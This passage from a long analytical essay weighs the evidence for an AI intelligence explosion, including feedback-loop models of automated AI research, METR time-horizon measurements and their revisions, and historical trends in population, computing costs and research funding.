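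What happens next depends on how much harder the second doubling is. If it needs six papers, two systems take three months to write them. If the doubling after that needs 18 papers, four systems take four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half. If the work keeps growing at that ratio, each later doubling comes faster, and the number of systems reaches infinity eight months after the start. Because the workforce also doubles each time, progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last and slows if it takes more.

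Eth and Davidson summarise this as r, the number of times software doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the feedback equation, p equals 2 − 1/r. The table assumes the first doubling takes one month. Eth and Davidson consider one or two months plausible once AI does all the research, and they estimate about six months for human researchers.

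| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | about 30-fold growth in ten months, then slower |
| 1 | 100% | about 4,000-fold growth every year |
| 1.4 | 82% | infinity after 5.6 months |
| 3 | 63% | infinity after 2.7 months |

Even the fizzle in the top row would be fast. Eth and Davidson compare progress in its first year to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which also comes partly from using more chips and spending more money.

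Their evidence on r came from Epoch AI, which had compared the growth in efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers in several fields. Its central estimate of r for image recognition was 1.4, with a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates were 3.5 for solvers of logic puzzles, 1.6 for methods that help AI learn games from less data, and 1.1 for linear programming, a technique for planning problems. The estimate for chess was 0.8, which supports Felten about chess but not about the other fields. Thorstad is right that ideas become harder to find, but r already accounts for that. It would be about 5 for transistor density on the figures of Bloom and his co-authors, even though each doubling took more effort than the last.

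These estimates make an explosion plausible but don't show that it is likely. The range for image recognition includes values above and below 1. Epoch AI measured how efficiently models train, while the simple example depends on how efficiently they run. The estimates also attribute every gain to research effort, although researchers also had more compute for experiments each year. If some of the gains came from the extra compute, the true return to research effort is lower, and a moderate correction would bring it below 1 in image recognition.

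Eth and Davidson also describe how growth could stay near the knife edge. People might restrict AI research whenever progress seemed too fast and relax the rules whenever it seemed too slow, much as governments did with restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Growth would then look roughly exponential because of politics, and we couldn't infer the strength of the feedback from its smoothness.

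### Whether scarce compute stops the loop

This scenario avoids the funding problem because, once AI can do the research, spending doesn't have to grow. Someone only has to pay to run the chips that already exist. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

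The workforce might be much smaller at first. A model may need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Each copy should need less computing as software improves, but a developer short of money might not be able to run enough copies to start the loop.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and adding a million automated researchers doesn't add any chips for their experiments. Eth and Davidson call this one of the two main obstacles to an explosion on fixed hardware, along with the months that each training run takes. They answer that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so software progress could keep reducing both obstacles.

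Whether that is enough depends on how large the experiments must be. Suppose a laboratory can run 1,000 small experiments a month, and these reliably show what will work in a large model. If software becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory can run 2,000. But if only full-scale tests are informative, and each new model is so large that testing it occupies the whole data centre, greater efficiency allows larger models but no more tests. The extra researchers can then help only by choosing tests more wisely. Past gains in efficiency therefore support Eth and Davidson's argument only if small experiments remain informative as models grow.

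If compute does hold the feedback below the threshold, the funding argument applies again. With r = 0.7 and a fixed number of chips, progress slows over time. If the number of chips keeps growing, software in Ord's version of the equation settles into steady exponential growth at a rate set by the growth in compute. Assuming that output is proportional to the number of automated researchers, software would double about 2.3 times for every doubling of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would then eventually halve the growth rate of software. Software progress would still depend on growth in compute, so a lasting slowdown in spending would slow both.

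### The length of an improvement cycle

The feedback equation assumes that every small gain immediately helps to produce the next, but an AI system has to finish an improvement before anyone can use it. In Forethought's paper, Ord compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If they are thirty metres apart, the noise grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. Steps that short hardly matter, but in AI research they can be long. Redesigning the software tools around a model can take seconds, while a better method for its main training run takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

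Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity in a finite time. If every cycle takes at least a month, a system completes at most 120 cycles in ten years. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite after ten years, however quickly the gains grow. Capability can reach infinity only if the cycles shrink fast enough for their total length to stay finite. Cycles of ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on add up to one year. Cycles of ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so capability is still finite at any given date.

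In the case with p = 1.5, a minimum of one month per cycle changes little at first. Suppose each cycle doubles capability. The first eight doublings take about 38 months and multiply capability by 256. The ninth would have taken three weeks, but with the minimum, it and every later doubling take a month. From then on, growth is exponential, at about 4,000-fold a year.

In the rough sequence Ord expects, human researchers first keep capability growing at a steady exponential rate. As AI takes over more of their work, cycles shorten and growth speeds up. When cycles can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and capability finally levels off as it approaches a ceiling. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. Some of them could stop an explosion well short of the greatest intelligence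 physics allows.

Growth can't become infinite if cycles have a minimum length, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that they can shrink towards nothing. Felten is therefore right that a literal singularity is unlikely. But there could still be an explosion in the ordinary sense, with growth too fast for people to foresee or control. If AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress, even though the shape of the curve had not changed.

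### How far AI already does AI research

When Eth and Davidson wrote in 2025, AI was already helping its developers, though mostly with small tasks. Several researchers told them that the coding assistant Copilot had roughly doubled their programming speed. METR's tests gave firmer evidence than these self-reports. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, made progress on two of seven demanding AI research tasks, building tools around other models and adjusting their training. In other tests, AI systems could beat human experts at some research tasks with a two-hour limit, but humans did better when both had more time.

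Those systems are now two years old. By August 2026, Ord could point to AI that writes code for new AI systems and runs experiments to improve them. He still called the known examples minor and the automation partial, but noted that leading companies increasingly talk of having AI design and build its own successors. Kokotajlo's estimate that AI makes programmers twice as fast is a forecaster's judgement, not a measurement, and it covers only the programming part of the work. If programming takes half of a research project's time and the rest takes as long as before, doubling programming speed shortens the project by a quarter.

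A speed-up of this kind doesn't show that a loop has begun to accelerate. AI could make every researcher 33 per cent more productive and then improve no faster, because the next gain is harder to find. Ord also warns against reading too much into a few good months. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, growth would be faster than exponential. Yet even if the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would never reach infinity. He argues that returns measured over a limited period are some evidence about the future, but can't confirm an explosion or rule one out.

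He thinks the length of the improvement cycle would be a better indicator, and suggests requiring leading laboratories to report how long their main training stages take. A shrinking cycle would be easier to interpret than a rising test score, since scores also rise when a company buys more chips. METR's time horizon is particularly unsuitable because a system that never failed at METR's tasks would have an infinite time horizon, but might still learn slowly or lack the creativity needed for research.

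Compute has also multiplied since AI began to help with AI research. Faster progress in 2025 and 2026 could come from the feedback, from the extra chips or from both, and capability scores alone don't show which. Nobody has yet observed the situation that Eth and Davidson's argument describes, in which AI does most of the research at a leading laboratory while the laboratory's stock of chips stays fixed.

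## Can the data tell an exponential from a curve that will flatten?

Kurzweil and his critics can look at the same record and disagree about what comes next, because an exponential and the early part of a logistic curve fit it almost equally well. Modis thought people would notice once a trend fell 15 per cent below an exponential. That may be true of transistors on a chip, which can be counted, but measurements of AI capability are much less precise.

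### When a bend becomes visible

Modis's comparison of the two curves implies that the percentage by which a logistic curve falls below the exponential it started on equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. At 10% of its ceiling, for example, it is 10% below the exponential. The table also shows the timing for a quantity that doubled every four months while far below its ceiling.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Time |
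|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 13 months before the inflection point |
| 25% | 25% | 6 months before |
| 50% | 50% | inflection point |
| 75% | 75% | 6 months after |
| 90% | 90% | 13 months after |

Suppose a measurement can be wrong by a factor of two either way. At the inflection point the true value is half of what the exponential predicts, so the measurement could still be consistent with the exponential. Six months later the true value is a quarter of the prediction, and a factor-of-two error can no longer explain the gap. In practice a forecaster would notice the flattening even later, because they have to estimate the original exponential from the same data, and a line fitted to the whole series tilts towards the bend.

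### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark each one as passed or failed. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals on most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. For the other tasks, it relies on estimates. Each AI then attempts every task several times.

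For each AI, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With h = 60 minutes and β = 1, an AI succeeds on 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. This is also a logistic curve, but it describes how one AI performs on tasks of different lengths, not growth over time. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so METR's method doesn't assume exponential growth.

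A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI systems are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who were new to the task, as a freelancer would be, and who needed longer than someone who already knew the project.

### The series and its revisions

The horizon has risen from a few minutes to many hours since 2023. METR published its first series in March 2025 and kept adding models to it. In January 2026, it re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks (METR, 2026). The table compares the two sets of estimates, in minutes, for five of those models.

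| AI | Released | Original estimate | January 2026 estimate | 95% interval in January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, raised the record to just under 12 hours. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its task suite gives unreliable results above 16 hours.

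The intervals for the newest models in the table span about a factor of two either way, which is as large as the gap between an exponential and a logistic curve at the logistic's inflection point. Telling the two curves apart is somewhat easier than these intervals suggest, because they allow for a completely different choice of tasks. If a new set of tasks raised every model's horizon by half, the shape of the trend wouldn't change.

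However, the January revision changed the models' estimated horizons in different directions. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. GPT-4's horizon fell by 35 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although the AI systems were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It had also timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks, so the upper end of the scale depends mostly on estimates.

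In March, METR (2026) removed a penalty from its fitting procedure that had mistakenly made the success curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 per cent. METR then tested other reasonable analytical choices and found that they affected the estimate for the leading model, Opus 4.6, the most.

- Other shapes for the success curve lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35 per cent.
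- Leaving out the tasks that are publicly available lowered Opus 4.6 by 40 per cent, to about seven hours, mostly because it had done very well on a handful of them.
- Correcting for errors in task lengths might lower the leading models by about 30 per cent, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60 per cent.

Better performance can even lower a model's measured time horizon. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

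At a doubling time of four months, a 40 per cent reduction equals about three months of progress, which hardly matters in a trend that covers seven years. But a logistic curve at 40 per cent of its ceiling is also 40 per cent below the exponential it first followed. The choice of tasks can therefore hide a bend of that size or produce a false one. In a January note for METR on the method's limits (2026), one of the original study's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

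Horizon estimates become less precise as AI improves. None of the tasks in the January suite takes a person more than 30 hours, and in a February progress report METR (2026) called the suite "now nearly saturated". Once an AI passes almost every task, the estimate depends on the few it fails.

### What the newest measurements rule out

METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve over time. It has seen no sign of slower growth, and without such a sign, small changes in the data lead to "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. The second is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling. But it also means that the lack of slowing so far doesn't rule out a ceiling, because a logistic curve shows little sign of slowing until it is a substantial part of the way there.

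However, the data can rule out low ceilings. METR published longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about one working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If a week is 40 hours and Astra is at most a factor of two below the original exponential, the ceiling is at least about 80 hours.

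This is still below the 167-hour working month that Kwa and colleagues used as their target. Nothing in the data suggests that growth will stop between 80 and 167 hours, but the curve's shape doesn't rule that out. A forecaster who expects the trend to reach a month needs another reason for confidence, such as knowledge of what the next models will train on.

The same AI systems may also follow different curves on different kinds of work. The November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. He reports that the length of real research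 tasks AI could do there with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. These data cover only four months at one company, but the work is closer than METR's tasks to the AI research that an intelligence explosion would require.

### A fitted ceiling and the models that passed it

Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data already fitted a flattening curve. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's original estimates for the 15 models that had set the state of the art between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. On this reading, growth in the time horizon stopped speeding up at that point.

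Ge and colleagues' result depends heavily on how they measured error. They minimized squared errors in the horizon itself, so a 10 per cent miss on GPT-4's 5.4 minutes adds about 0.3 to the total, while the same percentage miss on the newest model, Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, adds about 300. Codex-Max therefore counts about a thousand times as much as GPT-4, and the last few points mostly determine the curve. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10 per cent miss counts the same for every model.

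Those points did show slower growth. From o3 in April 2025 to Codex-Max in November, the horizon rose from 94 to 173 minutes, a doubling time of about eight months. But the data did not include Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as Codex-Max and had a horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original tasks. Ending the comparison with Opus 4.5 instead gives a doubling time of about four and a half months, which removes the slowdown. However, the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 on those tasks was very wide, from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

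Using logarithms is also a choice, and it gives GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds as much weight as GPT-5's of several hours. A forecast of the next few years could reasonably give recent models more weight, but a thousand times more is hard to defend. Ge and colleagues report an average squared error of 27 for their logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They chose their curve to minimize this error, while METR's minimizes a different one, and their curve also has an extra parameter.

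They don't state a ceiling, but it can be calculated, because a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point. In METR's original estimates, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes in August. The level at the inflection point in early June was therefore about 100 to 115 minutes, which puts the ceiling at 200 to 230 minutes, or less than four hours.

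Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in the month the paper appeared. METR had since changed its tasks, so that estimate isn't directly comparable with the paper's ceiling. Of the models in METR's comparison, GPT-5 gained the most from the new tasks, at 55 per cent. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about six hours, which is half of Opus 4.6's estimate and still below the seven hours Opus 4.6 scores without the public tasks. Mythos Preview and Astra are further above this adjusted ceiling. Their exact values are uncertain, but METR's errors are usually far too small to bring a working week down to six hours.

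A separate measure also points to faster growth. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a finding from METR's investigation of Anthropic's research this autumn. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on the company's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The index combines many tests and doesn't use task lengths, so the problems with METR's longest tasks don't affect it. This finding covers only one company's models, but even the low end of the interval means growth has sped up.

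The ceiling implied by the logistic fit was therefore wrong. Ge and colleagues had offered the fit to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not as a forecast of their own, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their curve also illustrates that fragility, since it matched the past closely but failed within weeks.

### Several flattening curves in a row

In a second argument that doesn't depend on that fit, Ge and colleagues suggest that AI capability is the product of several technologies, each of which follows its own logistic curve. The first was training on ever more text. Reasoning training, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, then multiplied what the underlying models could do. If one technology takes off as another levels off, total capability can keep rising steeply even though each technology eventually flattens.

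They prove this for a simplified case. Let σ be a logistic curve that rises from 0 to 1, and multiply k of them whose inflection points lie a distance α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα).

If α is at least 2, the product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, keeps growing until the last one, and then levels off at a value between ¼ and 1.

In this simplified case, growth slows with each technology that flattens. Suppose the product of five technologies doubles every four months. After one flattens, doubling takes five months. It takes nearly seven after two, ten after three, and twenty after four. Only an unusually long and precise record would show the first slowdown. To keep the doubling time constant, either new technologies have to arrive or the remaining ones have to grow faster. METR's doubling time has shortened since 2024, so if the model is right,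 new methods have more than made up for old ones that flattened.

Kurzweil could accept nearly all of this, because he also explains a long exponential as a chain of S-curves, although his paradigms replace one another instead of multiplying. His critics can accept it too, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that another technology will follow the last. Before the last curve flattens, the data don't show how many more will follow. Ge and colleagues conclude that only knowledge of the field can settle whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

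They also fitted a version with two technologies, the underlying models and reasoning, to METR's data. In this fit, the underlying models passed their inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The fitted curve gives almost the same horizons as METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off. Starting from o1's 39 minutes in December 2024, the seven-month doubling trend gives only about four hours for July 2026. Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February, so AI exceeded both curves before they were predicted to diverge.

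### Ten times longer is not always ten times harder

Another weakness of METR's scale is that it assumes a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, published in October 2026, the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which systems solved it, and allowed any relation between length and difficulty in which longer tasks are not easier.

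Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the length of a task over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI that can just manage three-minute tasks is therefore close to managing 30-minute tasks. Going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger gain in ability, even though both steps are tenfold and look equally tall on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard method did. The estimates changed most for models from the GPT-4 period with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new values fell outside METR's original intervals. They also found that an AI's attempts at a task either all passed or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if attempts were independent. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and METR can narrow its error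 bars substantially only by adding tasks.

They don't dispute the exponential pattern, and one of their results supports it. Their method also gives each AI an ability score based on its results on all the tasks. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly. So METR's straight line may represent steadily rising ability well, even where the minutes on its axis are inaccurate.

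Task length still matters for a forecast, because the forecaster wants to know when AI will be able to do a month of work. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with task length beyond 30 hours. If there is another stretch where it barely rises, the horizon could leap from a week to several months after a small gain in ability. If difficulty rises steeply instead, the horizon could stall and METR's curve could bend even while AI keeps improving at its old pace.

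### The population formula that ended on 13 November 2026

A much longer record can mislead too. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. It fitted estimates that went back about two thousand years:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

The growth is hyperbolic, with each doubling taking about half as long as the one before. The formula's denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026, and the predicted population becomes infinite. The date had a margin of about five and a half years either way, which allowed for noise in the population estimates but not for the possibility that the formula would stop applying.

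| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

For thirty years after publication, the formula underestimated population, but never by very much, so judged by the total alone it still looked sound in 1990. Yet population had stopped following it two decades earlier. Hyperbolic growth requires the percentage growth rate to keep rising, and the actual rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then fell. Under the formula, it would have passed 2 per cent in 1977 and 4 per cent in 2002. The break was therefore visible in the growth rate about twenty years before it was visible in the total. In METR's series, the corresponding warning would be a longer doubling time, though changing the tasks can also lengthen or shorten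 the doubling time.

The usual explanation for the long rise is a feedback loop. More people meant more inventors, whose inventions allowed the land to support more people, so the population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its own square. The loop broke because prosperity stopped producing larger families. Parents had fewer children as child mortality fell, women gained more education and contraception spread. Neither a food shortage nor any other limit visible in the population figures then available caused the change. On 13 November 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people, and the population was growing by less than 1 per cent a year.

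## What past recessions, wars and funding cuts did to computing and AI research

World population stopped following its hyperbolic curve in peacetime and without a famine. Kurzweil's supporters claim that computing, by contrast, kept to its curve through two world wars and the Great Depression. There is too little evidence from before 1945 to support this. Computing improved quickly in every decade after 1945, but the pace varied widely, and the changes did not coincide with the recessions.

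### Computing before and after 1945

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared 253 devices, from pencil-and-paper arithmetic to the personal computers of 2006. He estimated how many standard computations each could do per second and the inflation-adjusted cost of those computations, including wages and running costs. The table shows how fast that cost fell. His rates are logarithmic, so 69 per cent means that the cost halves every year.

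| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computing | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| before 1945 | 0.6% | more than a century |
| 1945–55 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 74% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 14 months |

Nordhaus can't distinguish the growth rate before 1945 from zero. He dates the break to about 1944, although a neighbouring year would fit the data almost as well.

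Kurzweil's doubling time of three years for 1910–1950 is an average, which can hide a long flat stretch followed by a jump. In Nordhaus's earlier working paper, *The Progress of Computing*, a fixed amount of computation cost about $4,100 in 1900, $5,000 in 1940 and $46 in 1950. Computation per dollar therefore doubled about every eight years on average from 1900 to 1950, but all of the improvement came after 1940.

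The evidence for the 1930s is particularly weak. The working paper lists only five machines from that decade, and none from 1930 to 1932, when the US economy was collapsing. Two were commercial products, the IBM 601 and the Marchant Model M calculator. The others were the Z1 and Z2, which the engineer Konrad Zuse built in Berlin, and a relay calculator at Bell Labs. Nordhaus estimated that computing on the Z1 or the Bell Labs machine cost more than paying a clerk to do it by hand. He found 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered the data reasonably reliable for only 12. The Depression therefore couldn't have interrupted exponential growth in computing, because there was hardly any growth at the time.

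The Second World War pushed the trend in computing upwards. The British government paid for the codebreaking computer Colossus, and the US Army paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer. These projects would probably not have found that money in peacetime. The war also stopped some work, as when Allied bombing in Germany destroyed Konrad Zuse's Z3 computer.

After 1945 the pace of growth in computing varied more than threefold from one decade to another. Between 1975 and 1985 it was so slow that computing became about four times as expensive as it would have been at the previous decade's rate. Growth then accelerated and made up the loss by about 1989. This is good evidence that growth can recover from a slow decade, but it isn't evidence about recessions, because Nordhaus couldn't establish what caused the slowdown.

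### Research during the Depression

The Depression did not stop technological progress in general. Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, measured multifactor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. In the US private economy outside farming, it grew by 2.3 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941, compared with 2.0 per cent a year in the decade before and 1.3 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948.

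The result depends partly on the end year. The economist John Kendrick, whose data Field used, stopped at 1937 and found growth of only 1.6 per cent a year across the private economy. Field objects that 14 per cent of workers were still unemployed in 1937, and productivity tends to look low when the economy is running below capacity. He prefers 1941, when unemployment had fallen to about 10 per cent but most US wartime spending was still to come.

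Economists still disagree about how strong productivity growth was in the 1930s. *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) presents new estimates with better coverage of services and workers' skills. It finds lower productivity growth than earlier researchers had, and rejects the claim that the 1930s had the fastest growth of the century. This lowers the decade's rank but doesn't show that progress stopped.

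In *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, Field (2026) reports that research employment rose from 6,274 in 1927 to 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. Companies were hiring chemists and engineers while they dismissed other workers. The Depression shows that research can expand while the economy shrinks, but it doesn't show what happens when research loses its funding.

The war years had nearly the opposite pattern. Field reports that productivity in US manufacturing fell sharply between 1941 and 1945, as factories switched to unfamiliar products and ran short of materials, but computing advanced rapidly in the same years. The state of the whole economy is therefore a poor guide to progress in one field of research, which depends on who is willing to fund it.

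### The chip slumps of 2001 and 2008–09

More recent recessions are a better test because by then the chip industry had a regular trend, Moore's law, that a recession could interrupt. When the dot-com boom ended, world chip sales fell by almost a third in one year. The financial crisis caused a smaller fall of 11 per cent between 2007 and 2009.

Chip makers increase transistor density by introducing new manufacturing processes, which are named after lengths in nanometres. Each process in the table fits roughly twice as many transistors into the same area as the one before.

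| Year | World chip sales | New process at Intel |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $204 billion | – |
| 2001 | $139 billion | 130 nm |
| 2003 | $166 billion | 90 nm |
| 2005 | $227 billion | 65 nm |
| 2007 | $256 billion | 45 nm |
| 2009 | $226 billion | 32 nm |
| 2011 | $300 billion | 22 nm |

Sales fell twice, but Intel still introduced a new process every two years. The processes of 2001 and 2009 are weak evidence that a slump doesn't disrupt this schedule, since Intel had developed them and started building the factories before sales fell. Those of 2003, 2005 and 2011 also arrived on time, and they are stronger evidence because Intel did much of the work on them during or soon after a slump.

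Intel could afford to keep investing during downturns. Its revenue fell by about a fifth in 2001, yet it spent more on factories and equipment than in 2000 and kept its research budget almost level. In February 2009 it announced that it would invest $7 billion in US factories for its 32-nanometre process. Weaker companies struggled, and the German memory maker Qimonda filed for insolvency in January 2009.

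This supports Kurzweil's view that competition keeps companies investing in bad years, though the slumps were short. More than twenty companies could make the most advanced chips of 2001, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can make today's, so a mistake or a cash shortage at one of them would matter more.

### Research budgets in a downturn

Intel's behaviour was unusual. Barlevy (2005), in *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?*, found that either spending on research and development (R&D) or the number of research staff at US companies fell in almost every recession year between 1954 and 2002. In theory they should do more research in a recession, because engineers are less busy with production. The exception was the early 1980s, when research kept growing at its earlier rate. Computing nevertheless improved more slowly between 1975 and 1985 than in any other decade after the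 war, so research spending alone doesn't explain its pace.

A shortage of credit can't be the whole reason companies cut research in recessions. Barlevy examined companies with at least $50 million in cash or a net worth of at least $150 million, roughly the top third of his sample on each measure. Their research growth fell even more clearly in recessions than the average.

Barlevy (2007), in *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development*, suggests that competition is one reason research falls in recessions. Once a company introduces an invention, rivals learn from it and start to take away its profits. The inventor earns most in the first few years, so it wants those years to fall in a boom. Kurzweil expects competition to protect research in a recession, but if Barlevy is right, competition also gives companies a reason to postpone it. Barlevy concludes that this delay probably makes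 the effects of economic shocks on output last too long.

Crouzet and Eberly find that R&D investment falls only mildly in downturns, while investment in equipment and buildings is among the most cyclical parts of the economy. They think uncertainty gives companies a reason to delay buying machines but also a reason to experiment. AI algorithms and training compute have advanced together, but a company in trouble might keep its researchers and postpone its next data centre. Algorithms would then keep improving for a while as growth in training compute slowed.

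### The end of Dennard scaling

A more serious break in computing began around 2005, when chip sales were rising. For thirty years, smaller transistors had also been faster ones. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained why in 1974. A chip's power use is roughly proportional to

number of transistors × capacitance × voltage² × switching speed.

Capacitance is the amount of charge a transistor has to move per volt, and it shrinks with the transistor's size. If engineers cut every dimension and the voltage by 30 per cent, twice as many transistors fit on the chip. Each one switches about 1.4 times as fast and uses half as much power, so the chip gets faster without getting hotter.

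Dennard scaling, in which lower voltages kept a chip's heat steady as its transistors shrank, ended when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. At very low voltages, transistors leak too much current even when switched off. If the voltage stays the same, each smaller, faster transistor uses as much power as the old one, so a chip with twice as many gives off twice as much heat.

Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 66 megahertz in early 1993 and 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, an increase of about 41 per cent a year. Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz version that autumn. Its fastest desktop chip of 2024 could briefly reach 6.2 gigahertz, an increase of less than 3 per cent a year over two decades. At the earlier rate, the fastest chip would have reached about 120 gigahertz by 2014.

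As transistors kept shrinking, more fit on each chip, and chip makers used the extra ones to put several processors on a chip. This only helps if programmers can divide the work into parts that run at the same time. The computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson estimate that single-processor performance grew by 52 per cent a year from 1986 to 2003, 23 per cent a year from 2003 to 2011, and less than 4 per cent a year after 2015.

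AI suffered less than many other uses of computing, because neural networks consist largely of multiplications that can run in parallel. The break ended growth in processor speed while another quantity kept rising. That partly supports Kurzweil, whose forecast doesn't depend on processor speed alone. But the loss of ever-faster processors may be one reason computing has fallen behind his formula. The break also shows that a trend can flatten for decades because of physics, without a recession or funding cut.

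### The AI winters

An AI winter is a period when interest in AI research and funding for it fall sharply. In the best-known cases, sponsors or customers had decided that AI wasn't delivering what researchers had promised, or that they could get the same results more cheaply.

Machine translation lost its funding before the rest of AI research. US agencies had spent about $20 million on it over a decade when they asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess the results. The committee concluded in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and that there was no shortage of translators. US government support then almost disappeared for more than ten years. Research continued in Canada and Europe, and a Canadian program was translating weather bulletins by the late 1970s. Some American work also survived,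 and the US Air Force began using a commercial program called Systran in 1970.

In 1973, Britain's Science Research Council published a critical survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. He argued that methods that solved small puzzles would fail on real problems because the number of possibilities grows explosively with the size of the problem. The council withdrew most of its support, especially for robotics, and only a few universities kept substantial AI groups. Large-scale funding returned ten years later with the £350 million Alvey programme, a response to a Japanese computer project. Meanwhile, researchers at Edinburgh had developed an influential version of the programming language Prolog, which used the same approach to programming as the Japanese project.

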